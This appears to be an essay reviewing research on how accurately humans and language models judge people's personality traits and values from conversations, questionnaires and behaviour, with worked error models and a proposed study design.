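Experiments can control how much a judge sees. In *The Effect of Information on Consensus and Accuracy in Personality Judgment*, Blackman and Funder (1998) had 360 people each watch one of six targets on videotape for 5–10, 15–20 or 25–30 minutes. Those who watched longest agreed better with the targets' self-descriptions than those who watched for 5–10 minutes, but they agreed no better with one another. A likely reason is that shared stereotypes lead judges to agree even when they have seen very little.

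More time doesn't always improve accuracy, even within the first few hours. Letzring, Wells and Funder (2006) found that strangers who had talked for 50 minutes or three hours judged each other more accurately than strangers who hadn't talked at all, but three hours was no better than 50 minutes. Accuracy did improve when the conversation contained more relevant information. Similarly, Peters and colleagues found that their chatbot learned more from 15 messages when it asked about personality than when it made small talk.

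All of these judges could see or hear the person. *Rich Contexts Do Not Always Enrich the Accuracy of Personality Judgments* tested how having only text affects a judge's accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned 92 students to talk to a stranger for ten minutes by internet chat, by telephone or face to face. They then compared each student's ratings of the stranger with an average of the stranger's self-ratings and ratings by friends or relatives. Students judged extraversion and neuroticism most accurately face to face, but conscientiousness and openness most accurately in text chat, perhaps because judges pay more attention to what a person says when no voice or face distracts them.

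People show their values mainly in what they say, so using only text may hurt judgments of values less than judgments of extraversion. This is only a guess, because the experiment didn't measure values and had about 30 people per condition. Judges were also very inaccurate after ten minutes in every condition, with average correlations between .01 and .20.

### From the typical person to a particular one

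Someone who has just met Ana has to fill the gaps in their knowledge of her, usually with assumptions about what people are generally like. The psychologist David Kenny's weighted average model treats an impression as a mixture of such assumptions and what the judge has observed. A simplified version is:

impression = (k × typical person + n × what the judge has observed) ÷ (k + n)

Here n is the number of observations, and k is the number of observations that the judge's starting assumption counts for. Suppose k is 10, the judge starts by assuming that Ana rates security 4, as the typical person does, and everything she does points to a 5. After two observations, the judge's impression is (40 + 10) ÷ 12, or 4.2. After 30, it is (40 + 150) ÷ 40, or 4.75, because Ana's behavior now outweighs the starting assumption.

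Biesanz, West and Millevoi (2007), in *What do you learn about someone over time?*, tested this prediction on people who had known each other for different lengths of time. With longer acquaintance, distinctive accuracy increased and typical-person accuracy decreased, as predicted. Correlations for raw profiles and for single traits generally stayed the same.

The gain and the loss can cancel out in a raw profile correlation. In the earlier example with four values, Model B had learned something about Ana, but its raw correlation with her ratings was lower than that of Model A, whose estimates were based only on the average person. A researcher who tracked a chatbot's raw profile accuracy over several months could therefore conclude that it had learned nothing about its users when it had learned a lot. Measuring the two kinds of accuracy separately would prevent this mistake.

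The formula also shows why a good starting assumption matters. The model that judged the chats with Day gave low scores to values nobody had mentioned, so in effect it started below the typical person's scores. It would have needed a lot of evidence about each of those values just to reach the typical score.

### A program that learned from Facebook Likes

The best-known study of how a machine's accuracy in judging people grows with more information about them predates chatbots. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) studied 86,220 Facebook users who had completed a 100-item Big Five questionnaire. They fitted a statistical model relating people's answers to the pages they had "liked", such as those of bands, films and products, then used it to predict the personalities of other users. Its predictions had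 an average correlation of .56 with self-ratings, compared with .49 for ratings by a Facebook friend.

The researchers then varied the number of Likes. The program needed about 10 Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 to do better than a friend or housemate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227.

Each improvement required more Likes than the one before. The program needed 60 more Likes to go from a colleague's accuracy to a friend's, and another 230 to reach a spouse's. Yet Connelly and Ones's averages suggest that the second step is smaller (.35 to .45, compared with .20 to .35). The figures for colleagues, relatives and spouses came from earlier research on other people, so they don't show that the program was more accurate about the participants than their spouses were.

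A chatbot's accuracy may not follow the same curve. The Facebook program had already estimated, from data on thousands of people, how strongly each Like was related to questionnaire scores, so it could weight each additional Like accordingly. A language model without such training relies on what a remark appears to mean. More text gives it more cues, but it may still weight them badly. For example, it could misread every joke about money in the same way.

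### Language models with more text

In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani (2025) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the posts of 294 Twitter users, most of whom had supplied 100. The model estimated each user's Big Five traits and stated how confident it was in each estimate. The researchers then repeated this with fewer and fewer posts per person.

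As the number of posts fell, the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and self-ratings approached zero for all five traits. More text therefore helped, at least for the traits GPT-4o could judge at all. With all the posts, agreement was moderate for neuroticism and conscientiousness but low for the other three, and it could be negative for openness.

GPT-4o's confidence fell too, but it remained fairly high even when its estimates had become almost worthless. A second test used 2,347 essays in which students wrote whatever came to mind for 20 minutes. The model's best correlations on these were between .25 and .29. It tended to be more confident when it gave someone a high score, and its more confident estimates were, if anything, less accurate. Newer models' confidence may match their accuracy better. If it doesn't, methods that rely on it will be less accurate, such as the one Koo and colleagues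 used to weight private conversations. Chatbots will also be worse at detecting when they have too little evidence and should ask for more.

In *ChatGPT 4 and personality prediction*, Eslami, Cheetham and Valizadeh studied 36 people who used ChatGPT for 12 weeks and completed a ten-item personality questionnaire. GPT-4 then estimated their traits from what they had typed. Their report is a conference poster and gives few details.

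| Trait | Correlation with self-ratings |
|---|---|
| Neuroticism | .40 |
| Openness | .20 |
| Agreeableness | .17 |
| Conscientiousness | .14 |
| Extraversion | .03 |

Only the result for neuroticism was statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about .08 to .64. With five traits, there is a 23% chance that at least one result would be significant even if GPT-4 couldn't judge any of them. The average of the five correlations is .19, not much above the .12 that Peters and colleagues found after 15 messages with an ordinary assistant. With only 36 people, chance could easily explain the difference.

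GPT-4 also overrated people with low scores and underrated people with high ones, so most of its estimates were near the middle. Eslami and colleagues treat this as a bias to correct, but it may be partly sensible, since a judge with little evidence makes smaller errors by staying close to the average.

The poster doesn't compare estimates from the first week with estimates from all twelve weeks, so it can't show whether accuracy grew. Length doesn't guarantee accuracy, since models did badly even with the 555 long interviews that Zhu and colleagues used.

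### Why a hundred conversations may be little better than ten

Suppose Ana keeps every religious holiday but talks to her chatbot only about work. After each conversation, the chatbot estimates how much she values tradition. Some of its errors are random, because some remarks lead it to estimate too high and others too low, and these mostly cancel out when it averages its estimates over many conversations. But religion is missing from every conversation, so the error this causes stays the same however often they talk.

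A small model shows the effect on accuracy across many users. Let their true scores on a value have a variance of 1. Each estimate contains a lasting error, which is the same in all of one person's conversations but differs from person to person, and a random error, which is new each time. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, then after n conversations:

correlation with true scores = 1 ÷ √(1 + lasting variance + random variance ÷ n)

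Suppose the random variance is 9 and the lasting variance is 1, so random error is a much larger problem than lasting error in any single conversation. After ten conversations, the correlation is 1 ÷ √(1 + 1 + 0.9), or .59. In the last column of the table, the lasting errors are half as large, which reduces their variance to 0.25.

| Conversations | Random error only | Random and lasting error | Lasting errors half as large |
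|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .32 | .30 | .31 |
| 10 | .73 | .59 | .68 |
| 50 | .92 | .68 | .84 |
| 100 | .96 | .69 | .86 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .71 | .89 |

With lasting error, the first ten conversations raise the correlation from .30 to .59, but the next ninety add only .10. Halving the size of the lasting errors makes ten conversations as useful as fifty would otherwise be. So a single question about how Ana spends her holidays could improve accuracy more than dozens of further chats about her work. These numbers are invented, but accuracy will level off like this whenever some error persists.

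The formula for judges who share mistakes gives the same result. In this example, the errors in any two of a person's conversations correlate at .10, so 100 conversations are worth only 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × .10), or about nine independent ones.

The chatbot's average also becomes steadier as conversations accumulate, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. *The more the better but more of which* (2020) found a similar problem with human judges. Accuracy increased as the researchers added situations rated by different observers, though by less each time, and much of the increase came from averaging out the observers' disagreements. Judgments were much more consistent from one situation to the next when one observer rated a person in every situation, much as a single language model does when it reads all of someone's chats.

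The model may underestimate how much accuracy improves over time, because people may discuss a wider range of subjects as they keep using a chatbot. Someone who first uses one for spreadsheets may later ask for help with a eulogy or a difficult conversation with her son. Lasting error would then shrink, much as roommates learn about each other by going through many different situations together. One participant in the study of private messages thought the profile from his longest relationship matched his questionnaire most closely because that relationship had covered so much of his life.

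It could also be too optimistic. Conversations from the same month often concern the same exam or illness, so they contain less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated conversations. Stored memories could also turn one random mistake into a lasting one, for example if the software wrongly notes early on that "the user isn't religious" and gives the model this note before every later conversation.

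The formula also leaves out errors that are the same for every user. These don't affect a correlation across users, but they can still make the chatbot rank a person's values in the wrong order, however many conversations they have.

### An experiment to draw the curve for values

None of the studies discussed here has measured how accurately a language model judges the same people's values after different numbers of conversations. Researchers could test this by asking several hundred people to complete the PVQ a week before they first talk to a chatbot, and again six months later to check whether their values have changed. A model would then fill in the questionnaire for each person from the first conversation alone, the first five, the first ten, and so on. It would need a "no data" option, and the researchers would have to report typical-person and distinctive accuracy separately at each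 point.

Every point on the curve should include the same people. Users who talk to a chatbot for six months probably differ from those who stop after a week, and they may be easier to judge for reasons unrelated to the amount of text. Friends and relatives, ideally several per participant, could also rate the participants' values as a check on the self-reports. Connelly and Ones calculate that if two judges' ratings correlate .30, it takes ten judges to produce an average with a reliability above .80.

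To separate the effect of how much people talk from the effect of how many topics they cover, the chatbot could ask a random half of the participants about parts of their lives they hadn't mentioned and let the other half talk about whatever they liked. If missing topics are the main obstacle, accuracy should level off early for people who choose their own subjects and keep rising for those who answer questions. Comparing the software's stored notes with the full transcripts would show how much the notes lose or distort.

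Yun and colleagues or Koo and colleagues could run a rough test with the conversations and PVQ answers they already have. They could cut the conversations off at successive dates and have a model judge each person's values from each portion. With so few people, any change in accuracy for a single value would be very uncertain, but distinctive accuracy across all the values might show whether the later conversations had helped.

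## Testing judgements of values against what people do

The experiment on acquaintance, like most studies so far, would treat people's PVQ answers as their true values. When those answers are wrong, a model that judged someone's values more accurately could get a worse score. Behaviour is a check that doesn't depend on people's opinions of themselves, although it is much weaker than one might expect.

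### Where questionnaire answers go wrong

Some wrong answers are accidental. One woman in the study with Day, for example, misread several questions. When a value's score is the average of three items, ticking 2 instead of 5 on one of them lowers the score by a full point.

Ideals are harder to spot. Ben may give the item about caring for nature a 5 because he admires people who do and means to become one of them, though he has never given up anything for the environment. Someone whose concern for nature already guides what she buys and how she travels could give the same answer.

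People may also flatter themselves. *On being better than average in values* compares people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of "most other people" on the 57 PVQ items. The table gives some of the averages for 993 adults in three countries, on the usual scale from 1 to 6.

| Value | US: self | US: others | China: self | China: others | Malaysia: self | Malaysia: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
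| Benevolence | 5.06 | 4.54 | 4.52 | 4.30 | 4.81 | 4.80 |
| Universalism | 4.66 | 4.14 | 4.41 | 4.07 | 4.52 | 4.53 |
| Hedonism | 4.55 | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.38 | 4.21 | 4.59 |
| Achievement | 4.23 | 4.59 | 4.07 | 4.22 | 4.58 | 4.81 |
| Power | 2.99 | 4.07 | 3.45 | 4.03 | 3.30 | 4.19 |

In all three countries, people thought power mattered much more to others than to themselves. Even the Americans and Chinese who valued power most thought others valued it just as much, and the Malaysians who valued it most thought others valued it more. The gap also appeared among 363 other Americans who rated themselves and then rated others ten weeks later (2.75 for themselves, 3.97 for others), so it didn't come from making both ratings in one sitting.

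If the participants were typical of the people they had in mind, their average self-rating for each value should match their average rating of other people, and where the two differ, at least one must be wrong. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the ratings of other people. They call the self-reports "probably genuine" because earlier studies found little sign that people adjust their value ratings to look good.

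Two other results fit that explanation. Among 227 Israeli students, the bias was larger when they compared themselves with their whole university than with their own department. Polish friends and spouses rated dominance only about a third of a point higher than the targets did, while the Americans rated power more than a point higher in other people than in themselves. The samples and scales differ, but the gap seems to shrink as people get closer to whoever they are judging, so much of it probably reflects a low opinion of strangers. Some of it may still be self-flattery, because even the Polish judges rated the targets less flatteringly than the targets rated themselves.

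Disagreement between a model and a user about how much the user wants power is hard to interpret. If the model's rating is higher, it may be right about something the user won't admit, or it may just repeat what people generally assume about strangers.

### Why behaviour can't simply overrule the person

Suppose Carla says that her family comes first but works 60 hours a week. An observer might conclude that she puts achievement first. Carla could answer that she hates the hours, works them to pay for her son's treatment, and would stop if she could. Schwartz defines values as goals that people consider desirable, so her considered view of what is worth pursuing is part of what it means for her to hold a value, not just evidence that she holds it.

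But if Carla passed up every easy chance to spend an evening at home, never regretted it and never tried to change, it would be hard to say what her claim meant. Behaviour counts against a stated value mainly when the person had a real choice and is content with what they chose. Guilt suggests that the person does hold the value, since people seldom feel guilty about neglecting something they don't care about.

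What the person gave up also matters. In his chapter for the European Social Survey, Schwartz notes that churchgoing serves several values but works against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. A keen surfer who leaves good waves to attend church gives up more than a retired man with nothing else planned on Sunday, so her attendance is better evidence of her priorities, though it still doesn't show which value motivated her.

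### How strongly each value shows in behaviour

The standard study of this question is Bardi and Schwartz's *Values and Behavior* (2003). They chose common behaviours that should mainly express each of the ten values, then compared how often people did them with how much they held the values. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) explains that each set of behaviours correlated most with the value it was meant to express, and also positively with the neighbouring values. But the strength of the relation varied a lot. The examples in the table come from later studies that used the same method.

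| Value | Relation to behaviour | Example of a behaviour that expresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Strong | Doing risky things for the thrill |
| Tradition | Strong | Celebrating religious holidays |
| Hedonism | Moderate | Buying oneself things one doesn't need |
| Power | Moderate | Manipulating people to get one's way |
| Universalism | Moderate | Avoiding products that harm the environment |
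| Self-direction | Moderate | Learning something for the joy of it |
| Security | Marginal | Avoiding dark streets at night |
| Conformity | Marginal | Avoiding arguments so nobody gets angry |
| Achievement | Marginal | Working extra hard to impress the boss |
| Benevolence | Marginal | Keeping promises to friends |

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms hide part of the relation between values and behaviour. Most people keep their promises to friends, if only because their friends would be angry if they didn't, so keeping them hardly distinguishes the people who care most about loyalty. Nobody expects people to take up paragliding, so those who do probably want the excitement.

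A behavioural test would therefore work poorly for benevolence, the value most people put first, and best for stimulation and tradition. Behaviour would provide a clear check on judgements of tradition, for which casual chat gave the model in the study with Day little evidence.

Some behaviours don't correlate with any value even though values motivate them. Skimina and colleagues describe research by Lönnqvist and others on "value-ambivalent" behaviours, which different people do for opposite reasons. If half of all army recruits joined for adventure and half for a secure job, joining might show no correlation with either stimulation or security. A test that only recorded who enlisted would not measure whether a judge knew why each recruit had joined.

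To find such behaviours, Skimina and colleagues asked 374 people, seven times a day for a week, what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and how important nine values had been to them while doing it. This produced a record of 9,416 acts and the motives reported for them. But the method still relied on self-report, the original problem, because only the participants could report their motives.

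### The ceiling on a behavioural test

Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, describe the relations found in earlier research as usually weak to moderate. That limits how well any judge can do. If the judge's errors have nothing to do with the behaviour, then:

expected correlation with behaviour = judge's correlation with the true value × the value's correlation with behaviour

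The table applies this to three invented value–behaviour correlations. The last column shows roughly how many people a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting that a judge with an accuracy of .50 does better than guessing.

| Value's correlation with behaviour | Perfect judge | Judge with an accuracy of .50 | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| .60 | .60 | .30 | 85 |
| .30 | .30 | .15 | 350 |
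| .10 | .10 | .05 | 3,100 |

A behavioural test with 20 participants, the number in the study with Day, would be close to useless for nearly every value. A low correlation with behaviour also can't show that a judge is bad unless we know what a perfect judge would have scored.

A judge can exceed the ceiling only by using information other than the value. For example, Carla's husband may predict her churchgoing better than her true tradition score would, because he knows that her mother picks her up every Sunday. His prediction is useful, but it isn't evidence that he has judged her values accurately.

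Researchers can raise the ceiling by adding up many acts. Skimina and colleagues distinguish value traits, meaning what matters to someone in general, from value states, meaning what matters to them at one moment. A single act depends heavily on the moment, and much of that influence cancels out over a month. If each act correlates r with the value and c with every other act, the total over n acts correlates:

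r × √n ÷ √(1 + (n − 1) × c)

If a value correlates .15 with each act and the acts correlate .10 with each other, the value correlates .39 with the total of twenty acts. Adding more acts can't raise that correlation above .47, because the acts also share causes other than the value, such as how much money or free time someone has.

Lee and colleagues argue that the usual figures also look low because a value is more closely related to behaviour among people who consider it important than among those who don't. Somebody who cares deeply about novelty arranges her life around it, but people who are mildly indifferent to it may behave much like those who are completely indifferent. If this is right, behaviour is a better check on what people care about most than on their other values.

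### What others may know better than the person

How people behave can also settle some disagreements between them and those who judge them. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, had 165 students rate their own personalities, collected ratings from their friends and from strangers, and compared all three with the students' behaviour in laboratory tests. The most accurate judge depended on the trait. Students were the best judges of their own anxiety, friends did better on intellectual ability, and all three groups judged how outgoing the students were about equally well.

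Vazire argues that this is because people have the advantage in judging themselves on traits that are hard to see from outside, since only they have access to their own thoughts and feelings. They lose this advantage on traits that are very flattering or unflattering, because their wish to think well of themselves distorts their view.

Her study didn't cover values, but its explanation might extend to them. Enjoying novelty is fairly neutral, so there is little reason to distrust what people say about it. A wish for power is hard to see and embarrassing to admit, so neither the person nor their friends are ideally placed to judge it. A language model has no need to protect the user's reputation, which might help it judge unflattering values. But it has only the user's own account to work from, and people can flatter themselves in a chat as easily as on a questionnaire.

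Researchers have checked value ratings against outcomes such as grades, because teachers assign grades and students can't just claim them. Vecchione and Schwartz (2022), in *Personal values and academic achievement*, used students' own ratings and focused on self-direction and conformity, which earlier work on academic success had neglected. Researchers have also proposed using informants' ratings to predict grades. These would show that informants know something students don't only if adding them to students' own ratings improved the prediction.

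Even then, the informants might have known the grades. A mother who has seen a good school report may infer from it that her daughter is ambitious, so her rating would partly reflect the grades it is supposed to predict. The study needs to collect the ratings first, then test whether they predict later grades after allowing for earlier ones. Grades are a cleaner measure than self-report, but they also depend on ability and on what a school rewards, so they aren't a cleaner measure of achievement values.

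### Values in people's own writing

Questionnaires may be weak predictors of behaviour partly because they cover only values chosen in advance. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) asked 767 people to write about their guiding values and what they had been doing in the past week. Participants also completed an older Schwartz questionnaire. The researchers then used software to find groups of words that tended to occur together, such as words about faith or about family, and treated each group as a theme.

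The themes in people's essays about their values correlated with more of their everyday activities than their questionnaire scores did. Skimina and colleagues cite this work as showing that open-ended answers are more accurate than questionnaires. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the activities also came from an essay by the same person. Someone who likes to write about God will probably mention him in an essay on values and mention church in an essay on the past week, while someone equally devout but less forthcoming may mention neither. Such writing habits would raise the correlation with activities for the essays but not for the questionnaire.

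A record of behaviour that didn't come from the writer would avoid this problem. Bardi, Calogero and Mullen used such records for a whole society in *A New Archival Approach to the Study of Values and Value–Behavior Relations*. They counted value words in American newspapers from 1900 to 2000 and compared the counts with objective indicators of behaviour. This supports the idea that words carry information about values. It can't show that a person's words reveal that person's values, because a country's newspapers and habits can change together even if different people are responsible for each change.

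For chatbots, the main lesson from Boyd and colleagues is that people may describe priorities in their own words that don't match any single value on a fixed list of ten or 19. A woman whose religion is central to her life might score moderately on tradition, benevolence and conformity, and none of those scores would show how important her religion is to her.

### Simulating a thousand people from interviews

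*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model can predict individuals from what they say. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, on subjects from their life stories to their views on current social issues. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, completed a Big Five personality questionnaire, and played five economic games, in which players decide how much money to share, or whether to trust or cooperate with someone. To simulate each participant, the researchers gave GPT-4o the whole interview and had it answer as that person would.

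People don't always agree with themselves, so everyone answered the same questions again two weeks later. The researchers divided the simulation's score by the person's own consistency:

scaled accuracy = simulation's match with the person ÷ the person's match with themselves two weeks later

On the survey, the simulations gave the participant's own answer about 69% of the time, and participants repeated their own answers about 81% of the time, for a scaled accuracy of .85. The researchers also tried simulations based on much less information, either just the person's age, gender, race and political ideology or a short self-description.

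| What GPT-4o had to work from | Survey answers, scaled accuracy | Big Five, scaled correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour interview | .85 | .80 |
| Basic facts and political ideology | .71 | .55 |
| Short self-description | .70 | .75 |

A score of .85 does not mean 85% of the way to knowing someone perfectly, because a simulation given no information about a person can score well above zero by choosing the most common answer to each question, and even a score of 1 would not mean perfect knowledge. A simulation given only four basic facts about the person scored .71, so the two-hour interview added .14, or about 11 more correct answers per hundred questions.

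Scaled accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose Ben would answer yes to a question nine times out of ten. His answers on two occasions will match 82% of the time (.9 × .9 + .1 × .1). A simulation that always says yes will match him 90% of the time, which gives it a scaled accuracy of 1.10 (.90 / .82). A person's own consistency is a sensible benchmark, but a good judge should be able to exceed it.

In the Big Five results, a paragraph that people wrote about themselves was nearly as useful as a two-hour interview, perhaps because people describe themselves in a paragraph much as they do on a questionnaire. If they are wrong about themselves, they will make the same error in both, and the simulation will be scored as accurate for repeating it.

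The games come closer to behaviour. The scaled correlation for them was .66, and the interviews gave no significant advantage over basic facts or a short self-description. The two-hour life-story interviews evidently helped GPT-4o predict what a person would say far more than how the person would divide a sum of money. The interviews may still have contained information about generosity or trust, because five decisions in artificial games are a small and noisy sample of behaviour. Values are also only weakly related to single acts, so even a perfect judge of values might not have predicted the decisions noticeably better.

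Park and colleagues also ran the simulations through five social science experiments. The simulations reproduced the same four results that the human participants did, and their effect sizes correlated .98 with the human ones. This is impressive, but it concerns differences between group averages. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, so the simulations can match the group results even if most of them don't resemble the people they represent.

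### How much of the interview mattered

To see how much text the simulations needed, the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, equivalent to 96 of the 120 minutes. Scaled accuracy on the survey fell from .85 to .79. Simulations based on basic facts scored .71, so a fifth of the interview provided more than half of the full interview's benefit (.08 of .14).

A random fifth of a two-hour interview contains a little about childhood, work, politics and so on, while the first 24 minutes of an ordinary conversation might cover only one of these. So the result doesn't necessarily mean that a chatbot could learn most of what it needs in 24 minutes. The interviewer had made sure of the range of subjects, and the result fits the earlier argument that this range matters more than the amount of text.

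### Digital twins in later tests

Larger tests followed in 2025, mostly of "digital twins", which are simulations of particular real people. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, replaced the interview with questionnaires. About 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions over several sessions, and a language model used most of the answers to predict the others. Its predictions matched people's answers about 72% of the time, while people asked the same questions again repeated their own answers about 82% of the time. That is a scaled accuracy of .88, slightly higher than for the interviews, though on different questions.

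The same research group then tested twins on new material in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025). Peng, Gui and colleagues ran 19 studies on both the people and their twins and compared the answers on 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only about .2. At that correlation, if two people were picked at random, the one whose twin gave the higher answer would also give the higher answer about 56% of the time.

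A twin that tends to give the most common answers can be right on most questions and still barely distinguish one person from another. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than people's. Detailed information about each person made the twins better at predicting who would score higher than whom, but did little to improve their accuracy on exact answers or their estimates of the average.

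The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. These people may be easier to predict because the model's training text better represents people like them, or because they answer more consistently. The twins used models from 2025, and better models may predict more accurately from the same data. The correlation of .2 is also based on single answers, which are noisy, so it can't be compared directly with the .35 for values among Polish friends and spouses, which used scores averaged over several items.

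### From general priorities to a particular choice

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing a user's exact PVQ scores would let a chatbot predict which value the user would put first in a given situation. It used a dataset called Re3Culture, for which more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore completed the 21-item PVQ. Participants then chose realistic questions involving conflicting values, on subjects such as family duties or work, ranked the values that mattered to their answer, and wrote the answer.

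A language model translated the values people had ranked into Schwartz's ten. For pairs of these values, the researchers checked whether the one a person had ranked higher in that situation was also higher in their questionnaire. It was about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the conversion used for the digital twins, that is equivalent to a correlation of about .09. People's own questionnaire profiles matched their rankings better than the profiles of people with very different priorities did, so the questionnaire had some predictive value, though very little.

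One reason is that priorities change with the subject. Conformity carried more weight than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (.20 against .15), but self-direction carried three times as much weight as conformity in questions about personal life choices (.36 against .12). So a single ranking of the two values has to be wrong for one of these subjects.

But 53% probably understates what the questionnaire can do. The 21-item PVQ has only about two items per value, so errors in its scores will reverse the order of many values that are close together, and the translation into Schwartz's values must have added more errors. Participants also picked questions on which sensible people could disagree about what matters. Easier questions, such as whether to cheat a friend out of some money, would have produced more agreement between general and particular priorities.

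Also, these participants only ranked values and wrote answers, which shows how they reason about a situation but not how they would act in it. The test has one advantage over observing behaviour because participants gave their reasons. Yao and colleagues describe two people who both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation. A participant from Singapore cared about whether information was accurate, and one from China cared about public safety and social order. A judge who saw only their conclusions would have attributed the same values to both.

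Seeing a person's reasons doesn't always show which value they rank first. When a language model compared people's answers with their ranked values, it judged the two consistent 95.3% of the time. After Yao and colleagues swapped each person's top two values, it still judged them consistent 84.5% of the time. The drop is evidence that the order matters, as Yao and colleagues say, but the 84.5% is more important for inferring values from text. Most answers fitted either order, so a careful reader could tell which two values someone had in mind without knowing which came first.

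Chatbot companies have a great deal of behavioural evidence from users choosing between two replies. Yao and colleagues examined such choices in conversations about values or controversial subjects and had a model classify the reasons users gave. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the reply's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. The first figure was 10.4% even when the two replies differed most in their values. So a user who prefers the reply that praises ambition may just have found it better written.
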